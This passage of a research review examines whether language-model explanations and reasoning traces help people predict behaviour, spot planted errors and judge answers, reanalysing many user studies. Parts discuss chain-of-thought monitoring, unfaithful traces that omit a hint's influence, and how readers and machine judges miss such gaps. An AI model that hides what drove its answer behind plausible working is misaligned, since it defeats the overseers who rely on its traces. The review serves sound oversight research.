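Part of the gain also came from reducing one kind of error by the predictors. Without explanations, they tended to predict that the answer would change when it stayed the same. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4% of such cases without an explanation and 18.2% with one. The two strongest predictors made it less often even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

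The researchers, Mayne, Kang and colleagues, write in a summary that the metric is about whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour, but the experiments don't show that they do. All five predictors were language models, and the paper has no test with people.

### When people make the predictions

Experiments with people are older and smaller. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) trained 32 students to predict the outputs of two kinds of model. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made their predictions first without explanations, then again with explanations from one of five methods. The models were wrong on half of the cases, so knowing the true answer didn't help students predict the output.

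Across 2,166 responses, only two gains were clear. One method, LIME, approximates the model around a single input with a simple weighted sum and lists the features with the most weight. It raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). A method that showed students a similar known example raised accuracy by 9.53 points (about 1 to 18) when they had to predict the effect of altering an input. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so chance alone could produce one of these results. Practice might also have helped, because students saw the same cases twice.

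The students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but their ratings did not predict whether they then correctly guessed the model's output on the altered case. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

LIME and the other methods explained small classifiers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test on language models' own explanations, with people and machines as readers. The questions were yes-or-no, and a follow-up might change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups.

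People's accuracy at predicting the model rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the result as a modest improvement, but the increase in confidence seems more important for oversight because accuracy hardly improved with it.

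Participants' written reasons suggest that GPT-4's explanations helped when they stated a rule that people could apply to settle the follow-up. People had trouble when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Participants who were misled had sometimes guessed right before they saw the explanation.

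The machine readers gained far more than people did. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The comparison with people isn't exact, because these averages cover explanations from three models and people saw only GPT-4's. The machine readers could also apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. They weren't close substitutes for people, because on the questions that people answered, the machine's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

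### Whether machine results carry over to people

Language models may be unusual readers because they resemble the models they are predicting. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found that, on several tasks, machine readers could predict more than 70% of a classifier's outputs from the task description and category names alone. The classifier was wrong on half of the cases in these tasks, so the readers must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes without seeing any of its behavior. A person might not find the same cases confusing.

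*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* subtracts how well the predictors did without explanations, so this does not invalidate its gains. If anything, a machine that ignores explanations would make the explanations look less useful than they are. But machines and people start with different knowledge, so the gain for one is a poor estimate of the gain for the other.

People can also catch problems that model judges miss. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a trace is faithful and whether a particular reader can detect a problem from it are separate questions. In one of their two cases, a small DeepSeek model analysed computer code for security flaws. Three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, with access to the code, the trace and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched human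 labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across analyses by three models, the judges rejected only 4 of the 34 that people had labelled incorrect.

In one example, the DeepSeek model wrote that hidden end-of-text markers would make a program reserve too little memory for text it copied. The explanation was coherent but wrong, because the copying functions stop at the same marker as the function that measures the text. The machine judges accepted it, and two human reviewers rejected it. Across this model's analyses, the two reviewers' agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The machine judges' score with either reviewer was about 0.15.

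Li and colleagues present this as a case of a monitor failing for reasons other than unfaithful reasoning. Their evidence that the traces were faithful is weak. Altering an internal signal linked to finding vulnerabilities changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, but altering random signals changed it in 5 to 11. Their argument still holds, because the judges had everything they needed to recognise the errors, whether or not the traces were faithful.

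By contrast, in their other case, a language model correctly sorted 22 answers by whether a misleading hint from an authority had swayed them. But the model had the answer key, and every swayed answer was wrong, so comparing the final answers with the key would have worked just as well. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the traces were faithful, or whether they helped at all.

If an explanation helps machine readers, it contains usable information about a model's behaviour, but that isn't good evidence that people will use the information. Hong and Roth's results suggest that people may mostly become more confident. The most hopeful result for people is from Hase and Bansal's test of LIME, which gave students a short list of named features and how much each one counted. The test used census records from the same data as one of the seven sets of cases in *A Positive Case for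 Faithfulness*, so repeating that paper's census test with people would be a fairly direct way to find out whether they use the information in explanations.

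## Catching errors inside written reasoning

Predicting what a model will do next is hard, but people may find it easier to notice a fault in its written reasoning. The reasoning might contradict itself, describe something that isn't there, or skip a step that its conclusion depends on. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice each of these faults.

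### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

Park and colleagues used 400 moral scenarios, each consisting of an image and a short description. GPT-4V, a model from 2023 that can read images, wrote step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Once the researchers had checked that this reasoning was sound, they left some traces as they were and planted one fault in each of the others:

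- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it denied its original claim.
- For an invented detail, they added something plausible that neither the image nor the description supported.

Half of the traces ended with the verdict that human annotators had given the scenario, and half with the opposite verdict. Each of 800 online workers read one trace and said whether it contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

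| Trace | Flagged as faulty | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values, which measure how well readers told faulty traces from sound ones, are calculated from the paper's flag rates because the paper doesn't report them. For omissions, d′ is z(0.394) − z(0.155) = −0.27 + 1.02 = 0.75. The values are approximate because each person read only one trace, so the detection and false-alarm rates come from different people. The gap is still large, with people scoring about twice as high on contradictions and invented details as on omissions.

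Omissions also lowered people's opinion of the system the least. Among people who read a trace with an omission, 27.5% missed it and also gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. An appendix gives higher figures for omissions, 35% to 42%, which are inconsistent with the 27.5%, but the rate for omissions is the highest of the three either way.

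The wording of the question may partly explain this. People were asked about "a factual or logical error", and a missing step isn't obviously one. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing sentence too obvious to state. Those readers might have filled the gap without considering it an error.

A test with AI readers suggests that the wording of the question matters a good deal. Park and colleagues gave an AI judge the same kinds of trace with three different instructions:

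| Instruction to the AI judge | Omissions flagged | Sound traces flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Look for any of the three faults, with definitions | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Check in particular for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Defining the faults made the judge much better at recognising omissions. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised its detection rate further, but it then flagged half of the sound traces. Park and colleagues did not test these other instructions on people, so we don't know how many more omissions people would catch if they knew to look for them.

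### From missing premises to hidden causes

Unfaithful traces often leave something out, such as a hint that changed the answer. If readers miss omissions more often than other faults, they are probably poor at noticing this kind of unfaithfulness.

That is an inference the experiment did not test. The planted omissions were missing premises, not hidden causes. When a premise is missing, the conclusion no longer follows from what is written, so a careful reader can find the gap by checking the argument. A hidden cause may leave no gap, because a model that copies an answer can still write out valid working. Hidden causes of this kind should be harder to notice than the planted omissions, so 39.4% would be an optimistic estimate.

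Other hidden causes are easier to spot because they distort the argument. The model that took its trigonometry answer from a hint had to make up arithmetic to reach it, and people are better at catching false statements than gaps.

If the inference is right, faithful traces may help by mentioning the hint, which gives readers a statement to question instead of an omission to notice. Readers might still accept the statement, especially if the hint came from a professor. The experiment can't show whether faithful traces help, because Park and colleagues edited the traces and set the verdicts themselves, and did not vary how faithfully a trace described a model's decision.

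Omissions also seem to be common in traces that nobody has edited. Park and colleagues collected traces from six models and used GPT-5.2 to classify the faults in them. Omissions were the most common fault for every model, at roughly 56% to 68%. The paper reports these figures as shares of all traces, but they are more likely shares of the faulty traces, because a separate check found faults in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own traces.

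### Confident wording and agreeable verdicts

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the traces. Some contained hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", some were neutral, and some contained words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The three versions were almost the same length. Participants flagged 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Participants' agreement and trust ratings hardly changed.

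A confident tone made people flag traces less often, and Park and colleagues conclude that it makes people less likely to scrutinise the reasoning. But the published percentages appear to include sound traces, because they average about 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of trace (47.6%) and well below the average for the three faulty kinds (58.2%). If they do, some of the drop may be in false alarms, and we can't calculate from these figures whether people became worse at telling faulty traces from sound ones. The researchers also report that tone had the strongest effect on omissions, which suggests that at least part of the effect was harmful.

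People who missed a planted fault tended to agree more with the verdict. Their average agreement rating was 4.08, compared with 3.30 for people who caught the fault. Their trust rating was also higher, at 3.12 compared with 1.99. Both ratings from people who missed the fault were close to those for sound traces. This doesn't show which came first. People who agree with a verdict may look less hard for faults, but finding a fault may also make people disagree.

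Comparing right and wrong verdicts is more informative, because the researchers decided who saw which. "Right" here means only that the verdict matched the annotators' choice.

| Trace | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

A wrong verdict made people flag more traces of every kind, including sound ones. For omissions, d′, which measures how well people told faulty traces from sound ones, comes to about 1.25 when the verdict was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. So people missed more faults behind right verdicts because they needed more evidence before flagging a trace, not because they were worse at telling the two apart. The d′ of 1.25 is fragile because it depends on a rate of 4%, which is only four people in a group of about 100.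 Whether flagging a "sound" trace with the wrong moral verdict is a mistake is also debatable, since the reader may reasonably suspect that the argument went wrong somewhere.

Readers are least inclined to object to an explanation when they think the answer is right, which would make it harder to catch a model that copies right answers.

### Comparing formats for the same problem

Moral verdicts are open to dispute, so it helps to look at problems with definite answers. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 students to find planted errors in arithmetic, factual and logic problems. GPT-5 had solved each problem in six formats:

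- a direct answer, without a request for reasoning
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several separate solutions, with the answer that most of them reached
- Plan-and-Solve, which states a plan and then carries it out
- Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order
- Buffer of Thoughts, which applies a general template for that type of problem

Lim and colleagues planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in 42 traces. Each student looked at one problem in all six formats, some faulty and some sound, and either named the faulty step, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell. The researchers counted "can't tell" as a flag. The last column shows how many students chose each format as the most helpful overall, though five students saw no difference.

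| Format | Faulty traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Right step named | Most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Plain step by step | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several solutions | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

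Plain step-by-step traces had the lowest false-alarm rate, 7.7%, and when students named a step in them as faulty, they were right 95.5% of the time. For Plan-and-Solve, the most popular format, the figures were 19.2% and 57.1%. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that don't help them check the reasoning.

The table supports only part of this. Students flagged between 92% and 96% of the faulty traces in every format, so the format made almost no difference to whether they noticed something was wrong. Plain steps and Plan-and-Solve differ by three false alarms, which could easily be chance. The d′ values are about 2.8 for plain steps, 2.6 for Plan-and-Solve and 2.9 for direct answers, and with groups this small, one different response can change d′ by 0.3 or more.

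The difference in naming the right step, 21 of 22 compared with 12 of 21, is harder to attribute to chance, although it compares the best of six formats with one of the worst. Only six of the faulty traces were in the plain format and six in Plan-and-Solve, so the errors in one set may have been easier to locate. An error in a Plan-and-Solve trace might also appear in both the plan and the step that carries it out, leaving students unsure which to name.

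The students' preference for structured formats is also weak. Plan-and-Solve received 13 votes for most helpful format, and plain steps received 11. Plain steps came first as the format that made incorrect steps easiest to detect, with 16 votes to Plan-and-Solve's 6. The students' opinions on that question fit their results fairly well.

The design probably made the errors easy to notice. Each student saw six solutions to the same problem, so a step that differed from the other five solutions would stand out. The researchers also kept only the problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, which left 27 of 140. This makes the comparison between formats fairer, but it selects problems that were easy for the model, with traces of about four steps on average. An overseer's help would matter more on harder problems. Other models might write plans that are easier or harder to check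 than GPT-5's.

Lim and colleagues planted no omissions, so their high detection rates don't conflict with the results of Park and colleagues. Even when students named the step with the planted error, they often couldn't say what was wrong, and chose the right type of error only 43 out of 109 times.

### Displays that break a trace into steps

GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format, so the wording differed as well as the layout. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was presented. The study used school maths problems with solutions of four to seven steps, and planted nine kinds of error in them, including wrong calculations, confused units and missing steps.

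Each of 125 students used one of four displays. The first showed the solution as ordinary text. The second showed one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. The third showed the steps as lines of simple code and tracked each quantity. The fourth showed the solution as a diagram, with the quantities as boxes and the operations as links between them. The last three displays were interactive, and they also gave each quantity its own colour and listed the figures from the problem beside the solution.

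| Display | Correctly judged sound or faulty | Faulty step identified | Average time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students judged and located errors significantly better with each interactive display than with ordinary text. How accurately they judged the solutions did not differ significantly among the three interactive displays. Students also seemed a few seconds faster with the interactive displays, but no difference in time between any two displays was significant.

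The accuracy figures are less informative than they look, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were faulty. A student who called every solution faulty would have scored 90%, more than the average for any display. An interactive display could therefore have raised accuracy just by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one sound solution, which gives too little data on false alarms to rule this out. Accuracy at locating the error is better evidence, because a suspicious student would still have to pick the right step. It rose from 66.1% with text to 85.2% with the diagram.

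The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, location and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between displays have their own statistics and support the main finding on accuracy and location.

The improvement came mostly from the display, since all four displays presented the same reasoning and planted errors. The list of figures from the problem added a little content, and it may have helped students notice when a step used the wrong number. The experiment can't separate the effects of the list, colours, buttons and layout. It also can't show whether the displays help students catch missing steps in particular, because Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between displays for any single kind of error.

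A change of display can also make people miss more errors. *HoT* (2025), short for "Highlighted Chain of Thought", tested highlights that link facts in a question to the places where the answer uses them. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to a maths or reading question, and half the answers were wrong. The text was the same with and without highlights. Highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds, but the share of wrong answers that students caught fell from 72% to 55%, while the share of right answers they accepted rose from 79% to 84%. Highlights made students more willing to accept answers and, if anything, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1).

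The displays that Zhou and colleagues tested also used colour, but they evidently didn't lead students to accept more solutions, since that would have lowered the scores. This is possibly because those students had to say which step was wrong, which forced them to examine the steps. In the study with highlights, students only had to give a verdict, and a well-highlighted answer may have looked as if someone had already checked it. Neither study tested this explanation.

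### Adding automatic error warnings

Real traces can run to a hundred steps or more, and a clearer layout may not be enough for traces that long. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool that looks for errors before the reader does. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to work out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then checks factual claims by searching the web, and logical steps by translating them into formulas for a program that tests whether the conclusion follows.

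Readers see the whole trace as a row of points, with suspect steps in red and arcs showing which later steps rely on them. A second view groups the steps into summarised sections. Readers can click on a suspect factual claim to see the evidence for and against it, or on a suspect logical step to see the statements it was meant to follow from.

On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the tool found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues chose to catch more errors and accept more false warnings, arguing that a reader can dismiss a false warning more easily than find an unflagged error. One false warning can also lead to others. In one trace, the tool wrongly rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers and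 then flagged 18 steps in a row.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces and rated it, on average, 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps people find errors better than plain text does, but they did not test plain text, and they don't report how many errors people found or how long they took. Even a measured improvement would be hard to interpret, because the tool adds warnings and evidence as well as a new display. *ReTrace* (2025) compared interactive displays of a trace with the raw text, but it measured comprehension, trust and workload, not error detection.

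The two cases that Chen and colleagues describe in detail are still useful as examples. In one, a mathematics student traced a wrong answer back through a 97-step calculation to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. In the other, the model had to give the number of at-bats for the 1977 New York Yankees player with the most walks. The participant noticed that the model first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without finding new evidence.

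That participant also found an omission. He looked for important steps that weren't connected to the final answer and found that the model had gathered facts about a player called Roy White but never compared him with the others. The diagram showed this reasoning as a branch that stopped before reaching the answer. A display like this might make omissions easier to catch, but only when the trace includes the start of the abandoned reasoning, so it couldn't reveal a hint that the trace never mentions.

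### What a caught error implies about the answer

Readers who find an error tend to assume that it matters. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, students who named a faulty step said in 148 of 153 cases that the error affected the final answer. This seems to have been correct for those planted errors.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which analyzes how the steps in reasoning traces depend on one another, found that errors in individual steps seldom affect the final answer. Models make some of these errors in lines of reasoning that they later abandon, and they continue past others as if they hadn't made them. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice chemistry question can write down the wrong structure for a molecule and still choose the right option.

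A bad step is a good reason to doubt an answer only if the model relied on that step. Someone who rejects an answer because of an error the model didn't rely on may be rejecting a right one, as with the hypotenuse that a model miswrote and then silently corrected. Faithful explanations could therefore help people judge answers even if they don't help them find more errors.

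## Judging whether an answer is right from its explanation

People who ask a language model a question usually care more about whether to believe the answer than about which step is faulty, and many of them couldn't check the working. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people in this position by giving high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves.

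Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and said whether each answer was right. Every mistake cost 25 cents of a possible $2 bonus. There were five groups of 25 people:

- One group saw only the answer.
- Another also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace.
- The summary group saw a short version of the trace, written by another model.
- The one-sided group saw an argument that the answer was right. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote it after receiving the answer.
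- The paired group saw reasons why the answer might be right next to reasons why it might be wrong.

The table shows how often people accepted the answers, with d′ values calculated from those rates.

| Shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
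| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Paired arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, but many more right ones. Their judgements were correct as often as those of people who saw the paired arguments (60.4%). People who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest for people who saw only the answer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the paired arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

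Unlike the traces and the one-sided explanations, the paired arguments didn't make people more accepting overall. The paired group accepted 57.3% of answers, the same as the group with no explanation, while the trace group accepted 64.5% and the one-sided group 66.0%.

None of these differences is very secure, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which gives each d′ a margin of error of roughly ±0.35. The real margin is probably wider, since each person made eight of the judgements. The four kinds of explanation are indistinguishable on d′, and even the advantage of the trace over no explanation could be due to chance.

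### A real trace and another model's argument

The study comes fairly close to varying faithfulness, though it wasn't designed to. The trace is the text DeepSeek-R1 produced on the way to its answer, though it may leave out some of what mattered. The one-sided explanation can't describe how DeepSeek-R1 decided, because a different model wrote it under instructions to defend the answer. People responded to the two almost identically, accepting 75% of right answers with the trace and 74% with the one-sided explanation, and 54% and 58% of wrong ones. This is only suggestive, because the texts also differed in length and style, but there is no sign that the real trace helped people more.

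People also didn't recognise the trace as the real explanation. When asked whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the traces.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer almost regardless of whether it was right. The published percentages imply that they accepted 55 of 62 right answers (89%) and 43 of 51 wrong ones (84%), compared with 20 of 38 right answers (53%) and 11 of 49 wrong ones (22%) when they didn't find the trace helpful. With paired arguments that they found helpful, people distinguished right from wrong answers much better, accepting 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. People gave these ratings after deciding, though, so accepting an answer may have inclined them to call its explanation helpful.

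The paired arguments were not especially informative either. In one example, the model had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer was that someone who got −1 instead of 1 in one part of the calculation would end up with a different option, with no claim that the model had made this mistake. A reader who can't do the calculation learns only that mistakes are possible, which is true of every answer.

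A larger study also found that explanations can change how people feel about a model without improving how well they perform. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), 559 people worked on ten problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from a model. Those who saw a summary of its reasoning trusted it more than those who saw only its answers, but they didn't do any better on the problems.

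### Fact-checking with arguments for both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already tested paired arguments in fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written to fool players in a game. The workers were in five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia. The explanation group saw a short paragraph in which GPT-3.5, given the same passages, said whether the claim was true and why. The contrastive group saw two GPT-3.5 paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

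GPT-3.5's one-sided explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims, and the table separates these claims from the rest. For d′, anyone who reached the same verdict as the model counts as having accepted it, even if they never saw it.

| Shown with the claim | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
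| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

Overall, people given the explanation were about as accurate as people given the passages (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on claims the model got wrong, people given the explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than with no help.

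Showing arguments for both sides raised that figure to 56%. One reason is that people no longer had a single verdict to adopt, so they had to choose. Si and colleagues read the participants' comments and found that 41.8% of judgements rested on which side argued better. In another 26.9% of cases, the model gave the same answer for both sides, despite being told to argue for each, and people accepted that answer. For example, when the claim was that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over $100,000, the model wrote that there was more than one sled even in the paragraph meant to support the claim.

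The same change lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the model's one-sided verdict would have been right, because GPT-3.5 could also argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former New York Yankees manager, ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. GPT-3.5 wrote that he ranked third in the paragraph supporting the claim and fifth in the paragraph refuting it. Both paragraphs cited Wikipedia, so a reader who doesn't follow baseball has no way to choose between them, except perhaps by tone.

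This also explains why the contrastive arguments did no better than search. The search passages included all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims, so a patient reader could usually work out whether a claim was true. Readers given the contrastive arguments saw two interpretations of that evidence instead, one of which had to be wrong.

Adding the explanation to the passages didn't clearly help either. When the model was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with the passages alone. With 16 people in a group, that difference could be chance. The model's verdict may also have swayed some of the people with both, although they had evidently read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim.

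### Better judgement or less acceptance

The two studies had very similar results, although Palod and colleagues recommend paired arguments and Si and colleagues found that they involve a trade-off. In both studies, people who saw arguments for both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided explanation, but also fewer right ones. Arguing both sides mostly made people harder to convince, since d′ barely differed between the two conditions, at 0.54 and 0.44 in the exam study and 0.76 and 0.74 in the fact-checking study.

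Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of claims that the model gets right. Using the rates from the fact-checking study:

Accuracy with a one-sided explanation = 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

Accuracy with arguments for both sides = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

Arguments for both sides and a one-sided explanation lead to equally many correct decisions when the model's accuracy, p, is 0.60. Arguments for both sides do better below that, and the one-sided explanation does better above it. By the same calculation, the two are equal at 0.64 in the exam study. Palod and colleagues set the model's accuracy at 50%, where arguments for both sides do slightly better. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 78%, where the one-sided explanation leads by about six points.

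The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way however accurate the model is, though they might not if they noticed a difference in its accuracy. Still, it suggests that paired arguments would reduce accuracy with a model that is right nine times in ten. They could be worth using anyway if a missed error does much more harm than a needless check, as is often true in oversight.

One way to combine the benefits of both approaches might be to argue the other side only when the model is likely to be wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested roughly this. Crowdworkers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the law school admission test. Those who had help from a model, which was about as accurate as they were, all saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of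 the recommended answer, which for reviews meant highlighting the words that pointed to it. Others saw explanations of the two most likely answers, and another group saw the second explanation only when the model's confidence was low.

When the model's confidence was low, adding an explanation for a second answer made people agree with the model less, but their final decisions weren't significantly more accurate, because someone who distrusts the model's answer still has to find the right one. Explaining two answers every time didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

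### Contradictions and sources as warnings

Some wrong explanations include facts that contradict their own conclusion. In the fact-checking study, one true claim said, in fanciful language, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was a contradiction of this kind (40.7% of cases).

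Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, saw similar behaviour when they watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The model told one person that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted twice. People who noticed such contradictions asked more questions and trusted the model less. Another participant asked for sources and found that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board. But in the first round of tasks, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases.

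Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people each answered eight two-option questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three working links to sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
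| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more likely.

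Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong, but did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, an improvement in judgement that is unlikely to be chance with this many people. It occurred even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a link, so much depends on when people choose to check. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links a model supplies.

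Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions warned some readers, but most still agreed. The comparison rests on three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

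No right answer in that experiment had a contradictory explanation, so the results don't show how often such a warning would be a false alarm. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Its 68 participants each saw six answers to factual questions, with the model's reasoning either intact or containing a planted flaw. In the printed example, the model correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning begins by placing Miami in California.

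People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. If the other questions resembled the printed example, the answers with flawed reasoning were right, so accepting them was correct rather than a sign of overreliance. The flawed reasoning would then have led people to reject some right answers. Several participants wrote that they became wary when the reasoning didn't match the conclusion, even if the conclusion seemed correct.

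Sun and colleagues also added a sentence to some explanations saying that the model was confident or unsure. People accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with neither sentence and 84% with the unsure one. The researchers assigned these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so the sentences gave no information about it, but they affected people's decisions at least as much as a factual error did. The researchers also say that flawed reasoning reduced trust compared with showing no reasoning, but their experiment had no group without reasoning, so it could not test this.

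### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation contributes to *complementary performance*, where a person and a model together do better than either would alone, only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. This depends on how much time and effort the person needs to check the answer with the explanation's help.

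Their main example is a maze. Suppose a model says that a path exists from the entrance to the exit. Checking this without help means solving the maze, but if the model draws the path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science also have solutions that take a very long time to find but are quick to check. The check can confirm the model's answer but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

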